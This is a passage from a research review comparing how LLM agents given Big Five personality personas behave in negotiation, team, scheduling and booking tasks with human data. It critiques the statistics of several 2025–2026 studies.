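A task with several steps gives an assigned trait more chances to show, because an unkind opening message can provoke an unkind reply, and each reply affects what follows. It also gives other influences, such as the partner's behaviour and the rules of the task, more chances to outweigh the trait. Human data become scarcer as tasks grow longer. One comparison of negotiations includes matching human dialogues, and one experiment on teamwork put people and agents in the same teams. Most studies of planning, coding and tool use have no human data.

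### A dispute over a basketball jersey

*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses a role-played dispute between a buyer and a seller. The buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey online for a sick nephew and accuses the seller of sending the wrong one. The seller replies that the listing never named a player. They argue by text message about a refund, the negative review each has written about the other, and whether either should apologise. Each side's score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on which issues were settled in their favour and how much each issue mattered to them.

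The human data are 248 dialogues from the KODIS collection in which both players had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. Kwon and colleagues ran 500 dialogues between copies of GPT-4o mini, 250 between copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 250 between copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They sampled the agents' personality profiles to match the distribution among the people. They expressed each profile as 15 adjectives, three per trait, with "very" for a strong trait and "a bit" for a weak one.

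They then predicted each player's score from the player's own five traits, the partner's five traits and the player's role. These are the coefficients for the player's own traits and role, with an asterisk where the result is statistically significant:

| Effect on score | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.69 | −4.38* | −2.50* | −4.48* |
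| Extraversion | −2.18 | 1.67* | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | −0.31 | 0.28 | 1.72* |
| Neuroticism | −0.14 | −1.02 | −0.01 | −1.10 |
| Openness | −1.04 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 1.94* |
| Being the seller | −3.21* | 16.85* | −12.05* | −5.31* |

No trait significantly predicted people's scores, while agreeableness significantly lowered the score in all three models. This does not prove that the effect is larger in agents, because the effect in people could be just as large but estimated too imprecisely to detect.

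For agreeableness, two of the three models differ from people by more than imprecision in the human estimate can explain. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for people from about −2.6 to 4.0, which excludes the coefficients for GPT-4o mini and Gemini. If agreeableness had lowered people's scores as much as it lowered GPT-4o mini's, the human sample would have had about a 75 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Claude's coefficient of −2.50 is just inside the interval, so its difference from people could be due to chance.

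Conscientiousness had a significant effect in Gemini but not in people, even though the human coefficient was slightly larger. The human estimate was less precise, so counting significant traits would suggest a stronger effect in Gemini that the data do not support.

The coefficients for people and agents are also probably in different units. A predictor gets a smaller standard error when its values are more spread out. Role has the same two values in every group, so comparing a trait's standard error with role's gives an estimate of how spread out the trait was. Judging by the reported p-values, one unit of a trait was about one standard deviation among the people but only about half of one among the agents. The agents' slopes per standard deviation would then be nearly twice as steep as the table suggests, and the effect of agreeableness would differ even more between agents and people.

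Part of the agents' slope may come from the experiment's design. In the human data, agreeable people cared more about the apology, so Kwon and colleagues made agreeable agents give it more weight. Those weights also determine the final score, so agreeableness could change an agent's score without changing how it negotiated. This link is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it also exists among the people, and agreeableness did not lower their scores. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate analysis by role, the coefficient for GPT-4o mini was −2.62 for buyers and −3.32 for sellers, both closer to zero than the overall −4.38.

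Role, like traits, had a larger effect in agents than in people. Human buyers scored about 6 points more than human sellers. Claude's buyers scored about 24 points more than its sellers, and GPT-4o mini's buyers scored about 34 points less than its sellers. These gaps are twice the role coefficients, because role is coded as −1 for buyers and 1 for sellers. Agents may depend more than people do on whatever their prompt specifies, whether that is a trait or a side in the dispute.

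### Effects that people show and agents do not

More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, with the odds falling by about 23 per cent for each unit of neuroticism, and their partners were more likely to accept one. Kwon and colleagues suggest that emotionally sensitive people hesitate to commit themselves and that their partners try to appease them. Neuroticism did not affect any model's decisions in this way, and it had no significant effect on acceptance in the models overall. Claude accepted offers more often when it was introverted, but introverted people did not.

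GPT-4o also classified each player's remarks as cooperative, competitive, neutral or other, with 81 per cent accuracy. Extraverted people made more competitive remarks, such as threats and appeals to rules. The coefficient was 1.74 for people, 0.95 for GPT-4o mini agents and 1.07 for Gemini agents. At face value, extraversion had a little over half as strong an effect on agents as on people. If a unit of the trait was about half as large for agents, the effects were roughly equal.

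People and models differed more clearly in how the conversation unfolded. People established the facts before moving on to proposals and concessions, whereas the models mostly made proposals from the start and conceded earlier. In both groups, the overall mix of remarks varied little by personality.

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, compared anger in the same human dialogues with anger in dialogues produced by models. A classifier rated the anger in each message, and the ratings were added up over the conversation. People averaged 0.29, GPT-4.1 about 0.47 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 0.65, although the agents' profiles matched the human distribution. Anger also varied less between the models' dialogues than between people's, but neither difference measures the effect of a trait.

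### People and agents in the same team

It is hard to find studies in which agents with assigned traits and people separately do the same job with the same tools. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of human-machine teams, collected people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire, but only as supplementary information for comparing their behaviour with that of AI partners with assigned personalities.

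The closest match found is an experiment on making advertisements. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, measured the Big Five traits of 1,258 people in October 2024 and paired each of them with an agent. They randomly set each agent high or low in each trait with a line in its prompt. Each pair had 40 minutes to write display ads for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate an image, but only the person could submit an ad. Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 ads.

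More extraverted people produced ads with worse text, whereas extraverted agents improved the text, so the same trait can have opposite effects in a person and an agent who work together. More open people produced better text, and conscientious agents produced worse text. The sizes of these effects cannot be compared between people and agents, because every ad was a joint product and the agents' traits had only two levels, while people's varied by degrees.

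The effect of an agent's trait also depended on its partner. Ads by extraverted people with conscientious agents scored 0.39 standard deviations lower on quality than the two traits separately would predict. A possible reason is that the "conscientious" agents were mainly obedient. In the chat logs for this pairing and the two others with the largest losses, agents high in their assigned trait questioned their partners slightly less and took direction slightly more than agents low in it.

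Existing data may allow a better comparison. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the wider experiment, in which pairs of people also made the same ads in the same workspace. If those people answered the personality questionnaire too, researchers could estimate how a human partner's trait affects the ads and compare that with the effect of an agent partner's trait. Human and agent partners would still have somewhat different jobs, because people working with agents delegated more and made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text than people working with people.

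### Hostile teams that still finish the code

Besides the bargaining task with kind and unkind agents, Keluskar and colleagues ran two others, in which teams of three agents wrote computer games and teams of five developed research ideas. A judge model counted the milestones each team reached. All members of a team normally had the same persona, and the study did not compare the agents with people.

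A second model sorted the agents' messages into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements of a teammate's contribution. In coding, the share of acknowledgements fell from 56 per cent in ordinary GPT-4o teams to 7 per cent in disagreeable ones. It was also 7 per cent or less in disagreeable teams of the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4o agents mostly disagreed instead, while DeepSeek V3.1 agents made more suggestions and acknowledged fewer. Claude's agents called one another incompetent, and 43 per cent of their message segments were hostile, while GPT-4o's agents used no hostile language.

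For GPT-4o, the change has a Cohen's d of about 12, partly because teams given the same prompt behaved almost identically, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

The effect on results was much less uniform. Each cell shows the result without a persona, with the unkind adjectives and with a neutral description of a disagreeable person:

| | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Bargains that ended in agreement |
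|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 / 9.5 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 3.5 / 8.9 | 37% / 1% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 / 12.4 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.8 / 12.8 | 31% / 0% / 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 / 8.8 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.8 / 6.1 | 18% / 0% / 7% |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 / 10.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 11.8 / 12.4 | No agreements with any prompt |

The paper gives Claude's agreement rate without a persona as 40 per cent in one place and 31 per cent in another, and DeepSeek's coding baseline as both 10.7 and 12.1 milestones. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of a result.

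The unkind adjectives significantly reduced coding milestones only in Grok-3, but they reduced research milestones in every model except Claude. Keluskar and colleagues explain the difference by saying that code has to follow the rules of a programming language however rudely the programmers talk to each other, while a research idea emerges from the discussion itself. This resembles situational strength, because the rules of the language leave less room for personality to affect the result.

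The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. The confidence intervals imply only about ten coding runs per persona, compared with 30 for research. With ten runs, a study has less than a one in five chance of detecting a moderate effect (a d of 0.5), which is about the size of the effect GPT-4o showed in coding. The judge's ratings of code quality did not fall significantly in any model either, but GPT-4o's could not have fallen because its code had the lowest possible rating even without a persona. The type of product also doesn't easily explain Claude's research results, since its research teams did as well with personas as without them, despite having no such rules to follow.

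A small pilot placed one disagreeable agent in an otherwise ordinary team. In GPT-4o's research teams, milestones fell from 10.5 to 9.7 when that agent was in the first position, but to 4.2 when it was in the second. Depending on its position, one disagreeable agent could reduce milestones almost as much as a whole team of them. The effect of one agent's trait therefore cannot be calculated by dividing the team's effect by the number of members.

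### How much of the effect is in the adjectives

The neutral description avoided insults: "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy." With it, GPT-4o reached agreement in 16 per cent of bargains, compared with 1 per cent for the unkind adjectives and 37 per cent without a persona. The neutral description therefore still produced more than half of the percentage-point drop seen with the unkind adjectives. In the research tasks, it restored most of the milestones GPT-4o had lost, but few of those lost by DeepSeek and Grok-3.

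In conversation, the models behaved much less alike with the neutral wording. They hardly disagreed with their teammates, and their shares of messages other than acknowledgements ranged from 44 to 89 per cent. With the unkind adjectives, those shares had been within 2 percentage points of one another. Keluskar and colleagues conclude that the negative words amplify the effect of the trait but are not its only cause.

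However, the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the negative words from that of the trait, because the neutral text also describes a milder person. Someone who is candid and dislikes diplomacy may be only slightly less agreeable than average, while someone very unkind, selfish and distrustful is far less agreeable. Part of the difference between 16 and 1 per cent could come from this difference in agreeableness. Isolating the effect of the wording would require both descriptions to produce the same agreeableness score on a separate test.

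A deal also depends on the traits of both agents, because one must make an offer that the other will accept. The fall to 1 per cent therefore reflects two unkind agents bargaining with each other, and one unkind agent could do far better with an ordinary partner. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem in the jersey dispute by estimating the effects of a player's own traits and the partner's traits separately.

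The unkind GPT-4o agents negotiated but then declined to close the deal. They moved away from their opening offer in 90 per cent of runs, almost as often as agents without a persona. When Keluskar and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o agents never to accept, those agents moved away from their opening offer in 63 per cent of runs.

An agreeable persona had much less effect on communication. GPT-4o's share of messages other than acknowledgements went from 44 to 42 per cent, probably because training had already made the model cooperative. But the persona still raised the rate of agreement in bargaining, from 37 to 71 per cent in GPT-4o and from 31 to 60 per cent in Claude, though only from 18 to 26 per cent in DeepSeek. The paper describes GPT-4o's increase as the only significant effect of high agreeableness, but Claude's confidence intervals do not overlap either.

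### Choosing what to do next

An agent can express a trait through the order in which it does its work, as well as through what it says. Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, studied this because they wanted decoy agents that would look like real office workers to a hacker. They generated 500 daily schedules of activities such as email, meetings, lunch and exercise. An agent saw the time and its finished and remaining tasks, and chose what to do next until none were left. Its prompt described someone high or low in one of the Big Five traits, or specified no personality.

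Newsham and Prince judged the agents' choices against psychologists' descriptions of the traits, and no people did the task. GPT-4o's choices mostly fitted the descriptions. Conscientious agents moved work tasks earlier, while careless ones preferred reading, social media and personal time. Extraverted agents moved calls and meetings earlier, while introverted ones chose time alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo's order of activities changed much less from one trait to another.

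They also scored how far each agent departed from the original schedule, on a scale from 0 to 1, by counting the changes needed to turn one order into the other. Without a persona, GPT-4o scored 0.25. With any persona, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini both scored at least 0.46, and careless agents scored almost 0.9. Raising the temperature of GPT-4o without a persona from 0 to 1.6 only increased its score from 0.20 to 0.32.

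For every trait, both the low and the high persona moved the agents away from the schedule. Fitting a straight line from low to high would miss this, because the agent without a persona does not fall between the two. Some of the change may come from being given any persona at all, which a control persona without a trait would help to detect.

Agents given a conscientious persona rearranged the schedule considerably more than agents without a persona did, whereas conscientious people make plans and keep to them. The agents seem to have taken conscientiousness to mean putting work first. People might do the same if they had no appointments to keep, so only a human comparison could settle whether agents express the trait differently.

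### Traits that show as silence

Some traits show mainly in what a customer leaves out when booking a hotel or restaurant. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had one agent play a customer with an assigned trait and another act as the booking system, which searched a database and made the reservation. They ran 9,000 dialogues with GPT-4o, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

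On a questionnaire, the ten trait descriptions averaged 4.9 out of 5 for the intended trait. Two judge models then read the dialogues, named the three most visible traits and rated each of them. These are the scores for some of the traits, with zero for a trait that was not among the three:

| Customer | Questionnaire (1 to 5) | Visible in the dialogue (0 to 5) | Correct bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
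| Extraverted | 5.0 | 4.9 | 82% |
| Introverted | 4.6 | 1.0 | 91% |
| Disagreeable | 5.0 | 4.6 | 76% |
| Neurotic | 5.0 | 4.9 | 76% |
| Closed to new experience | 4.7 | 0.1 | 92% |
| Conscientious | 5.0 | 4.4 | 83% |
| Careless | 4.8 | 2.3 | 95% |

The judges detected introversion no more often than chance, and closedness even less often. But introverted and closed customers wrote only about seven words per message, compared with 12 to 37 for the others. Their traits changed their behaviour, but the judges mistook the short, calm messages for the model's usual style. Judges' ratings alone would have shown strong expression of extraversion and almost none of introversion.

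Careless customers got more correct bookings than conscientious ones. This may be because the careless customers asked for less and accepted what the system offered, which left fewer chances for mistakes. The result of a task is therefore a poor measure of a trait unless we know how the trait affects the result.

Describing a trait could also affect an agent that was not supposed to have it. When Shoaeinaeini and colleagues told the booking system that its customer was disagreeable, Qwen3 and Gemini became hostile themselves. They did better when they were given no label and had to adapt to the customer's messages.

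### Personas and other instructions

A persona can also make an agent worse at following its other instructions. Ji and colleagues took real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role and rewrote each request in two versions, one with the role and one without. Both versions included the same requirements that a program could check, such as a number of sentences, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued the conversation for three to five turns.

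With a persona, the share of answers that met every requirement fell in all eight models, by 17 to 30 percentage points. These are the changes in points for some of the models, including two kinds of quality scored by another model:

| | Following instructions | Expert depth | Complete procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
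| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

In one example, a user asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. When the request gave the model no role, the answer described a standard prediction program. When the request included "as a data scientist", the answer also covered how to handle rare cases and included a warning that the usual treatment with fluids could harm patients with brain injuries.

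The loss in following instructions was just as large after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, so longer answers do not explain it. The models mostly broke rules about an answer's content and were better at following rules about its format. Answers with a persona also tended to contain slightly more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for length.

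Although these personas were occupations, the side effect matters for studies of traits, which rely on agents obeying the task instructions. Suppose a seller's prompt says to stay close to the listed price. If adding a persona makes the seller less likely to obey, the rule constrains it less than it would a person, so the trait can affect the price more. A researcher could mistake this for amplification of the trait. Testing whether trait personas have the same side effect would require a control persona and a few rules unrelated to the trait.

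### Differences between models when nobody assigns a trait

Agents also differ in working style without any persona, and an assigned trait is added to that style. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 published records of agents doing tasks such as programming, research and customer service. They removed unsuitable records, limited the number from any one source, and analysed the remaining 27,803 runs by 80 models.

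They began with 318 features of each run, covering both the agent's actions and its choice of words, and statistically removed the effects of the task and the harness. Of the 318 features, 179 were stable across a model's runs on one kind of task. For 118 of those, models also ranked similarly on different kinds of task, and for 79 of the 118, differences between models accounted for at least 10 per cent of the remaining variation. These 79 formed six groups:

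| Factor | What an agent high in it does | Highest models | Lowest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step throughout the task | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
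| Responsible | Writes as if working with the reader, using "we" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with exclamations such as "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models near the average |

The names can mislead, since "responsible" describes how the agent writes, not whether it takes care. The 10 per cent threshold is also low. Among people, stable differences usually account for 20 to 60 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and those estimates include variation from changes of situation, which Zhao and colleagues removed beforehand.

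The models' Big Five questionnaire scores were nearly unrelated to these factors. Extraversion correlated with the energetic factor at 0.07, and agreeableness correlated with the responsible factor at −0.20, the opposite of what was expected. None of the trait and factor pairs that Zhao and colleagues had matched in advance correlated significantly. They contrast this with a correlation of about 0.30 between matching traits and behaviour in people. However, the p-values imply that about 65 models had questionnaire scores, so the true correlation for extraversion could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.31, which includes the human figure. The range for agreeableness, about −0.42 to 0.05, excludes it.

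Working styles have also changed across model generations. Newer models plan more (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and write less cooperatively (−0.68). GPT-4o, which many of the persona experiments used, is among the most talkative and responsible of the 80 models. An agreeable persona can do little to make such a model's language warmer, but it may considerably change the language of a terse newer model.

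## Whether an assigned trait varies with the situation

An anxious person who sells washing machines usually learns to sound calm with customers, and may fret all evening at home. People show a trait more in some situations than in others, and hold it back where it would do harm. An agent that sounds anxious to every customer therefore shows the trait more than a person does, even if the person is just as anxious at their worst.

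A situation can change people's behaviour without changing how much a trait affects it. In a snowstorm, kind and unkind bicycle sellers might both accept $10 less than usual, so the gap between them stays the same. If their manager is watching, the unkind seller might bargain almost as politely as the kind one, so the gap shrinks. To find out whether agents show a trait less in some situations, as people do, a researcher has to check whether the gap between personas high and low in the trait narrows in the same situations as the gap between people.

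### Person and context in people's online writing

In January 2026, Harry and colleagues concluded that people's expressed psychology depends mostly on context and that language models are "state-blind". Their evidence about people comes from Reddit posts, three by each user. One program counted emotional and social words from dictionaries, and another used GPT-4o to pick out revealing phrases. GPT-4o then used each set of clues to fill in questionnaires as if it were the author, which gave every post scores on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The intraclass correlation was 0.27, so most of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person.

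The intraclass correlation of 0.27 may be almost entirely noise. If every score were random, users' averages over three posts would still differ, with a third of the variance of single posts. Counting that variance as a real difference between people would give an intraclass correlation of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 0.25. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of between-person variance include this kind of error. If they did not correct for it, random scores would give about 0.25 on every scale, and their 26 scales range from 0.25 to 0.30. Correcting for it would reduce the average from 0.27 to about 0.04.

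They argue that noise would have produced more variation between the scales, but with 1,667 users, random scores would also give nearly the same value every time. Scores from their two methods were also barely correlated on single traits, averaging 0.06. Agreement on whole profiles was much higher, at 0.71, but possibly just because both methods score nearly everyone higher on benevolence than on gambling.

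The scores contain some information, since both methods found the five differences between forums that Harry and colleagues had predicted, such as more concern with achievement in posts about personal finance. But subtracting each forum's average lowered the intraclass correlation slightly, from 0.273 to 0.266. If forums explained most of the variation within people, the subtraction should have raised it by making the stable differences between people stand out more. The diary studies described earlier, with values from about 0.2 to 0.6, are a better guide to how much people vary.

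### What the "state-blind" test varied

Harry and colleagues sorted the Reddit profiles into six types, such as "Distressed-Vulnerable" and "Driven-Assertive". GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas, once with each profile and once without any. The researchers discuss the profiles as types of user whom a model should treat differently, but they prompted the models to be the person described and to "respond authentically as this person". The experiment therefore tested how well models play different characters.

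A separate program rated how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. The average was 0.77 for Llama, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Qwen. Harry and colleagues conclude that models respond to having a persona but hardly distinguish one persona from another. Their main evidence is that the profiles all moved the answers about the same distance from the no-profile answer, between 0.19 and 0.22. But answers can be equally far from the no-profile answer and still differ from each other. Even the most similar profiles gave answers that differed by about 0.17, which is not much less than their distance from the answers without a profile.

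Each model also answered each prompt only once, so there is no measure of how much two answers to the same prompt would differ. Answers to the same question would be fairly similar whoever gave them, because they share a subject.

The experiment never changed a character's situation, so it cannot show whether an anxious character becomes calmer at work. One answer does suggest that Llama shows an assigned trait too readily. When asked whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace, its distressed character replied that it was worried and might be overthinking the question, while many anxious people would answer an opinion poll without mentioning their nerves.

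Harry and colleagues suggest that training may cause the problem. They tested three reward models, which score replies so that developers can train a chatbot to write better ones. When the prompt described a distressed user, one reward model raised its score for a standard reply and two lowered theirs. Harry and colleagues treat any change as an error because the reply was the same. But GPT-4o wrote the reply without knowing about the user's distress, and a reply that ignores distress may be worse for that user.

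### One prompt in four conversations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave an agent a high or low level of one Big Five trait and had it talk to an agent without a persona in four situations. The agent with the trait had to answer friendly personal questions, demand a refund as a buyer, agree with the other agent on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a burning museum, and comfort someone who had received bad news. The experimental section does not name the model.

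In some of the results, the agents hardly adjusted to the situation. Agreeable agents used about 10 positive emotion words in every 100, and disagreeable ones used fewer than 5. Both rates were practically the same in all four settings, so an agreeable buyer in an angry dispute used about as many positive words as an agreeable agent making small talk.

A judge model's ratings of the conversations showed more change. It rated the dispute as tense and the small talk as cheerful, and its ratings showed larger personality differences in the small talk and the museum task than in the dispute and the comforting conversation. Han and colleagues regard this as adaptation to the social setting, in line with Whole Trait Theory, which defines a trait as a range of behaviour. However, the judge's prompt described the setting, so some of the change could come from the model's bias about how people behave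 in a dispute.

Han and colleagues also measured what the agents did in two of the tasks. By the end of the dispute, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 per cent of the refund, and disagreeable buyers less than 10 per cent. In the museum task, the researchers added up how many places each artwork had moved from the agent's original ranking. An agent that completely adopted its partner's ranking would score 12. Agreeable agents scored 6 or 7, and disagreeable ones less than 3. As a share of the possible movement, the gap was at least 30 per cent in the dispute and at least 25 per cent in the museum task. Agreeableness therefore affected the agents' concessions about as much in the dispute, where conceding cost them money, as in the museum task, where the aim was to cooperate.

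The refund task comes from the same collection of disputes as the basketball jersey experiment, in which agreeableness had no detectable effect on people's scores. Agreeable people may give way in a friendly discussion but still defend their interests in a dispute over money. If so, these agents expressed the trait where people would hold it back. The comparison is indirect, because concessions and scores measure different things and the agents' personas were stronger than most people's traits.

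The rates of agreement add little. All are multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests ten conversations for each persona. With so few, the difference in the museum task between extraverted agents, who agreed in 80 per cent of conversations, and introverted agents, who agreed in 40 per cent, is not reliable. Only the gap for neuroticism is larger than chance would easily produce, with neurotic agents agreeing in 90 per cent of conversations and calm ones in 30 per cent. The labels for this trait may be swapped, however, because neurotic agents also used fewer negative words than calm ones in the paper's word counts.

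### The anxious salesperson

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a salesperson in an electronics shop, a customer, or a friend having a chat. The prompt either described a person high in one Big Five trait or gave no personality, and some prompts also asked the model to speak as emotionally or as rationally as possible. For each combination of role, personality and style, they generated 20 ten-turn conversations in English and 20 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how strongly each trait showed.

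For each trait, Nagao and colleagues compared conversations with and without the persona and estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from each source. These are the results in English without any instruction about style:

| Rated trait | Persona | Role | Persona's effect depending on role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Conscientiousness | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Extraversion | 29% | 25% | 0% |
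| Agreeableness | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Neuroticism | 93% | 3% | 1% |

Only the last column bears on restraint. An agent told to be curious and imaginative expressed these traits differently in a shop than in a chat, as we would expect a person to. Extraversion also varied with role, but the persona raised it by about the same amount in each.

Neuroticism hardly depended on the agent's role. The prompt described someone "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying", and the agent showed all of these traits whether it was chatting with a friend or selling a microwave. The role did restrain the other traits, since salespeople with other personas had similar overall profiles. In the chats, every neurotic agent received the highest possible rating, even when told to sound rational. In Japanese, however, a neurotic salesperson told to sound rational seemed somewhat calmer than in English.

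These percentages would change with the strength of the prompts. Role could matter more if the prompt described a less anxious person, and the ratings may have missed differences between very anxious agents who scored near the top of the scale. Agreeableness has the opposite problem, because GPT-5.2 sounded agreeable without a persona. Still, GPT-5.2 is much newer than the models in most persona experiments, and it seems to have played the anxious salesperson as anxious all the time.

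The instructions about style also had large effects. In the chats, they accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rated conscientiousness and 45 per cent in agreeableness. But this is weaker evidence that agents respond to situations, because telling an agent to sound rational is another instruction about how to speak. The ratings of a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a correlation of 0.90 with Gemini's for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. No people rated the conversations.

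### Life events and places

*PTCBENCH* covers a wider range of situations than the other studies. A model took a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, then took it again after reading that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as marriage or divorce. The instructions included the model's earlier scores and said that the place and event "might subtly influence your thoughts and reactions", so a model that changed its answers was doing roughly what the prompt suggested.

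Scores on each trait run from 12 to 60. After a prompt about divorce, GPT-4o mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. If people's scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points, each change is about one and a half standard deviations. The changes in people that the paper cites are mostly below 0.2 standard deviations. However, the human studies followed people over time, while the model answered as someone in the middle of the divorce, so the two are not equivalent. People interviewed on the day of their divorce might also give much gloomier answers than usual.

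The paper concludes that models capture the direction of human change but exaggerate its size. Its table of life events gives little support for the claim about direction. Of 30 combinations of event and trait, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed in the same direction as people in about half, and GPT-4o mini did so in about a third. Many of the human effects are also so close to zero that their direction is uncertain.

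The table's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b are not usable. For each trait, every effect is a fixed multiple of the human effect, such as 1.5 times for Claude's neuroticism. Separate measurements would not produce such constant ratios. The figures also contradict the text. In the text, Claude's neuroticism rises by more than 14 points after divorce, but in the table it falls slightly. In the table for places, the same two models' figures are fixed multiples of Gemini's.

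Another experiment with GPT-4o mini combined situations with assigned traits. A persona low in neuroticism scored 1.4 points higher when the prompt placed it at work and 6.2 points higher during a divorce, so its score depended on the situation. A highly neurotic persona scored lower by nearly the same amount, 2.7 to 2.9 points, in a bar, at work, in a new marriage and in a divorce. Its starting score of 55 out of 60 left little room for an increase, but it could have fallen further in pleasant situations than in unpleasant ones.

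Two agent programs, AutoGen and CAMEL, also took the questionnaire, both running on GPT-4o mini. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by almost 20 points in several places, far more than GPT-4o mini's did on its own. The surrounding program can therefore affect how steady a model's answers are. Neither program did any task that called for conscientiousness, so their behaviour might have been much steadier than their answers.

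### Whether these findings conflict

The claim that models ignore psychological states and the evidence that their expression changes with context come from experiments on different things:

| Study | What changed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Harry and colleagues | The character, with the situation held constant | Text |
| Han and colleagues | Four kinds of conversation | Text, concessions and agreements |
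| Nagao and colleagues | Role and style of speaking | Text |
| *PTCBENCH* | Places and life events | Questionnaire answers |

The last three studies show that context affects what models write or how they answer. Harry and colleagues did not test this, so their results do not contradict it. "State-blind" is too strong a term for models that rate themselves as much more neurotic after reading about a divorce.

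Most of the evidence indicates that these changes do not resemble people's. GPT-4o mini reacted to life events far more than the published human figures would suggest, while GPT-5.2 showed only slightly less anxiety in a role where most people would try to reduce theirs. Agreeable agents gave up a large part of their refund in a kind of dispute where agreeableness had no clear effect on people. An agent can therefore overreact to situations in general and still fail to hold back its assigned trait when the situation calls for it.

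Han and colleagues think the variation in their agents is closer to human adaptation than to inconsistency, because it was coherent and suited the tasks. But coherent changes can still be larger or smaller than people's, or occur in different situations. Testing this would require people doing the same tasks, and none of the four studies included any. The findings about restraint also come almost entirely from text rather than actions. An agent could write anxiously to a customer and still quote the right price, just as the hostile programming teams in the previous section often finished their code.

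### Giving agents a sense of when a trait applies

Several groups have tried to make personas respond to situations by changing the model's internals. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trait Activation in Silicon*, argue that training makes models keep acting like helpful assistants, even under pressure that would make a person irritable or afraid. They call this "personality inertia". Their system, PD-LLM, has separate adapters for the two ends of each trait. For example, one adapter makes the model kinder and another makes it less kind.

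A second component describes the situation along eight dimensions that psychologists call DIAMONDS, which include duty, adversity, deception and sociality. The description determines how strongly each adapter acts. A character could be warm with a friend and cold with someone who has deceived them, without a new persona prompt. Because the adapters work in both directions, the system could in principle suppress a trait when a duty requires restraint. Li, Wu and colleagues report that PD-LLM stayed faithful to a character and adapted to changing situations better than other methods did. Matching people would be a harder test, since the character's behavior would have to change by the right amount in each situation.

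*Facet-Level Persona Control* follows trait activation theory more literally. This February 2026 system first prompts the underlying model to identify which parts of a personality the user's question calls for, then strengthens only those. For example, a request for writing advice brings out openness but not extraversion. This should keep irrelevant traits from appearing, but it would not make a nervous salesperson sound calm with a difficult customer, because that situation is highly relevant to anxiety. People hold their anxiety back in that situation because the job demands it.

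*Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that adjusts individual neurons, the units that make up each layer of a model. The model first answers questions on 30 topics, once with a prompt for the high end of a trait and once with a prompt for the low end. IRIS labels a neuron positive for that trait and topic if it is active at least 10 percentage points more often in the high answers. When a new question arrives, IRIS compares the model's activity with the stored pattern for each topic and gives more weight to similar topics. It then increases the activity of the positive neurons according to those weights and switches off some of the negative ones.

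The published formula weights the topics more evenly than the description suggests. If a new question has a similarity of 0.8 to one topic and 0.3 to each of the other 29, the matching topic gets 5.4 per cent of the total weight and each of the others gets 3.3 per cent. Neurons that count as positive for many topics therefore receive most of the adjustment, whatever the question.

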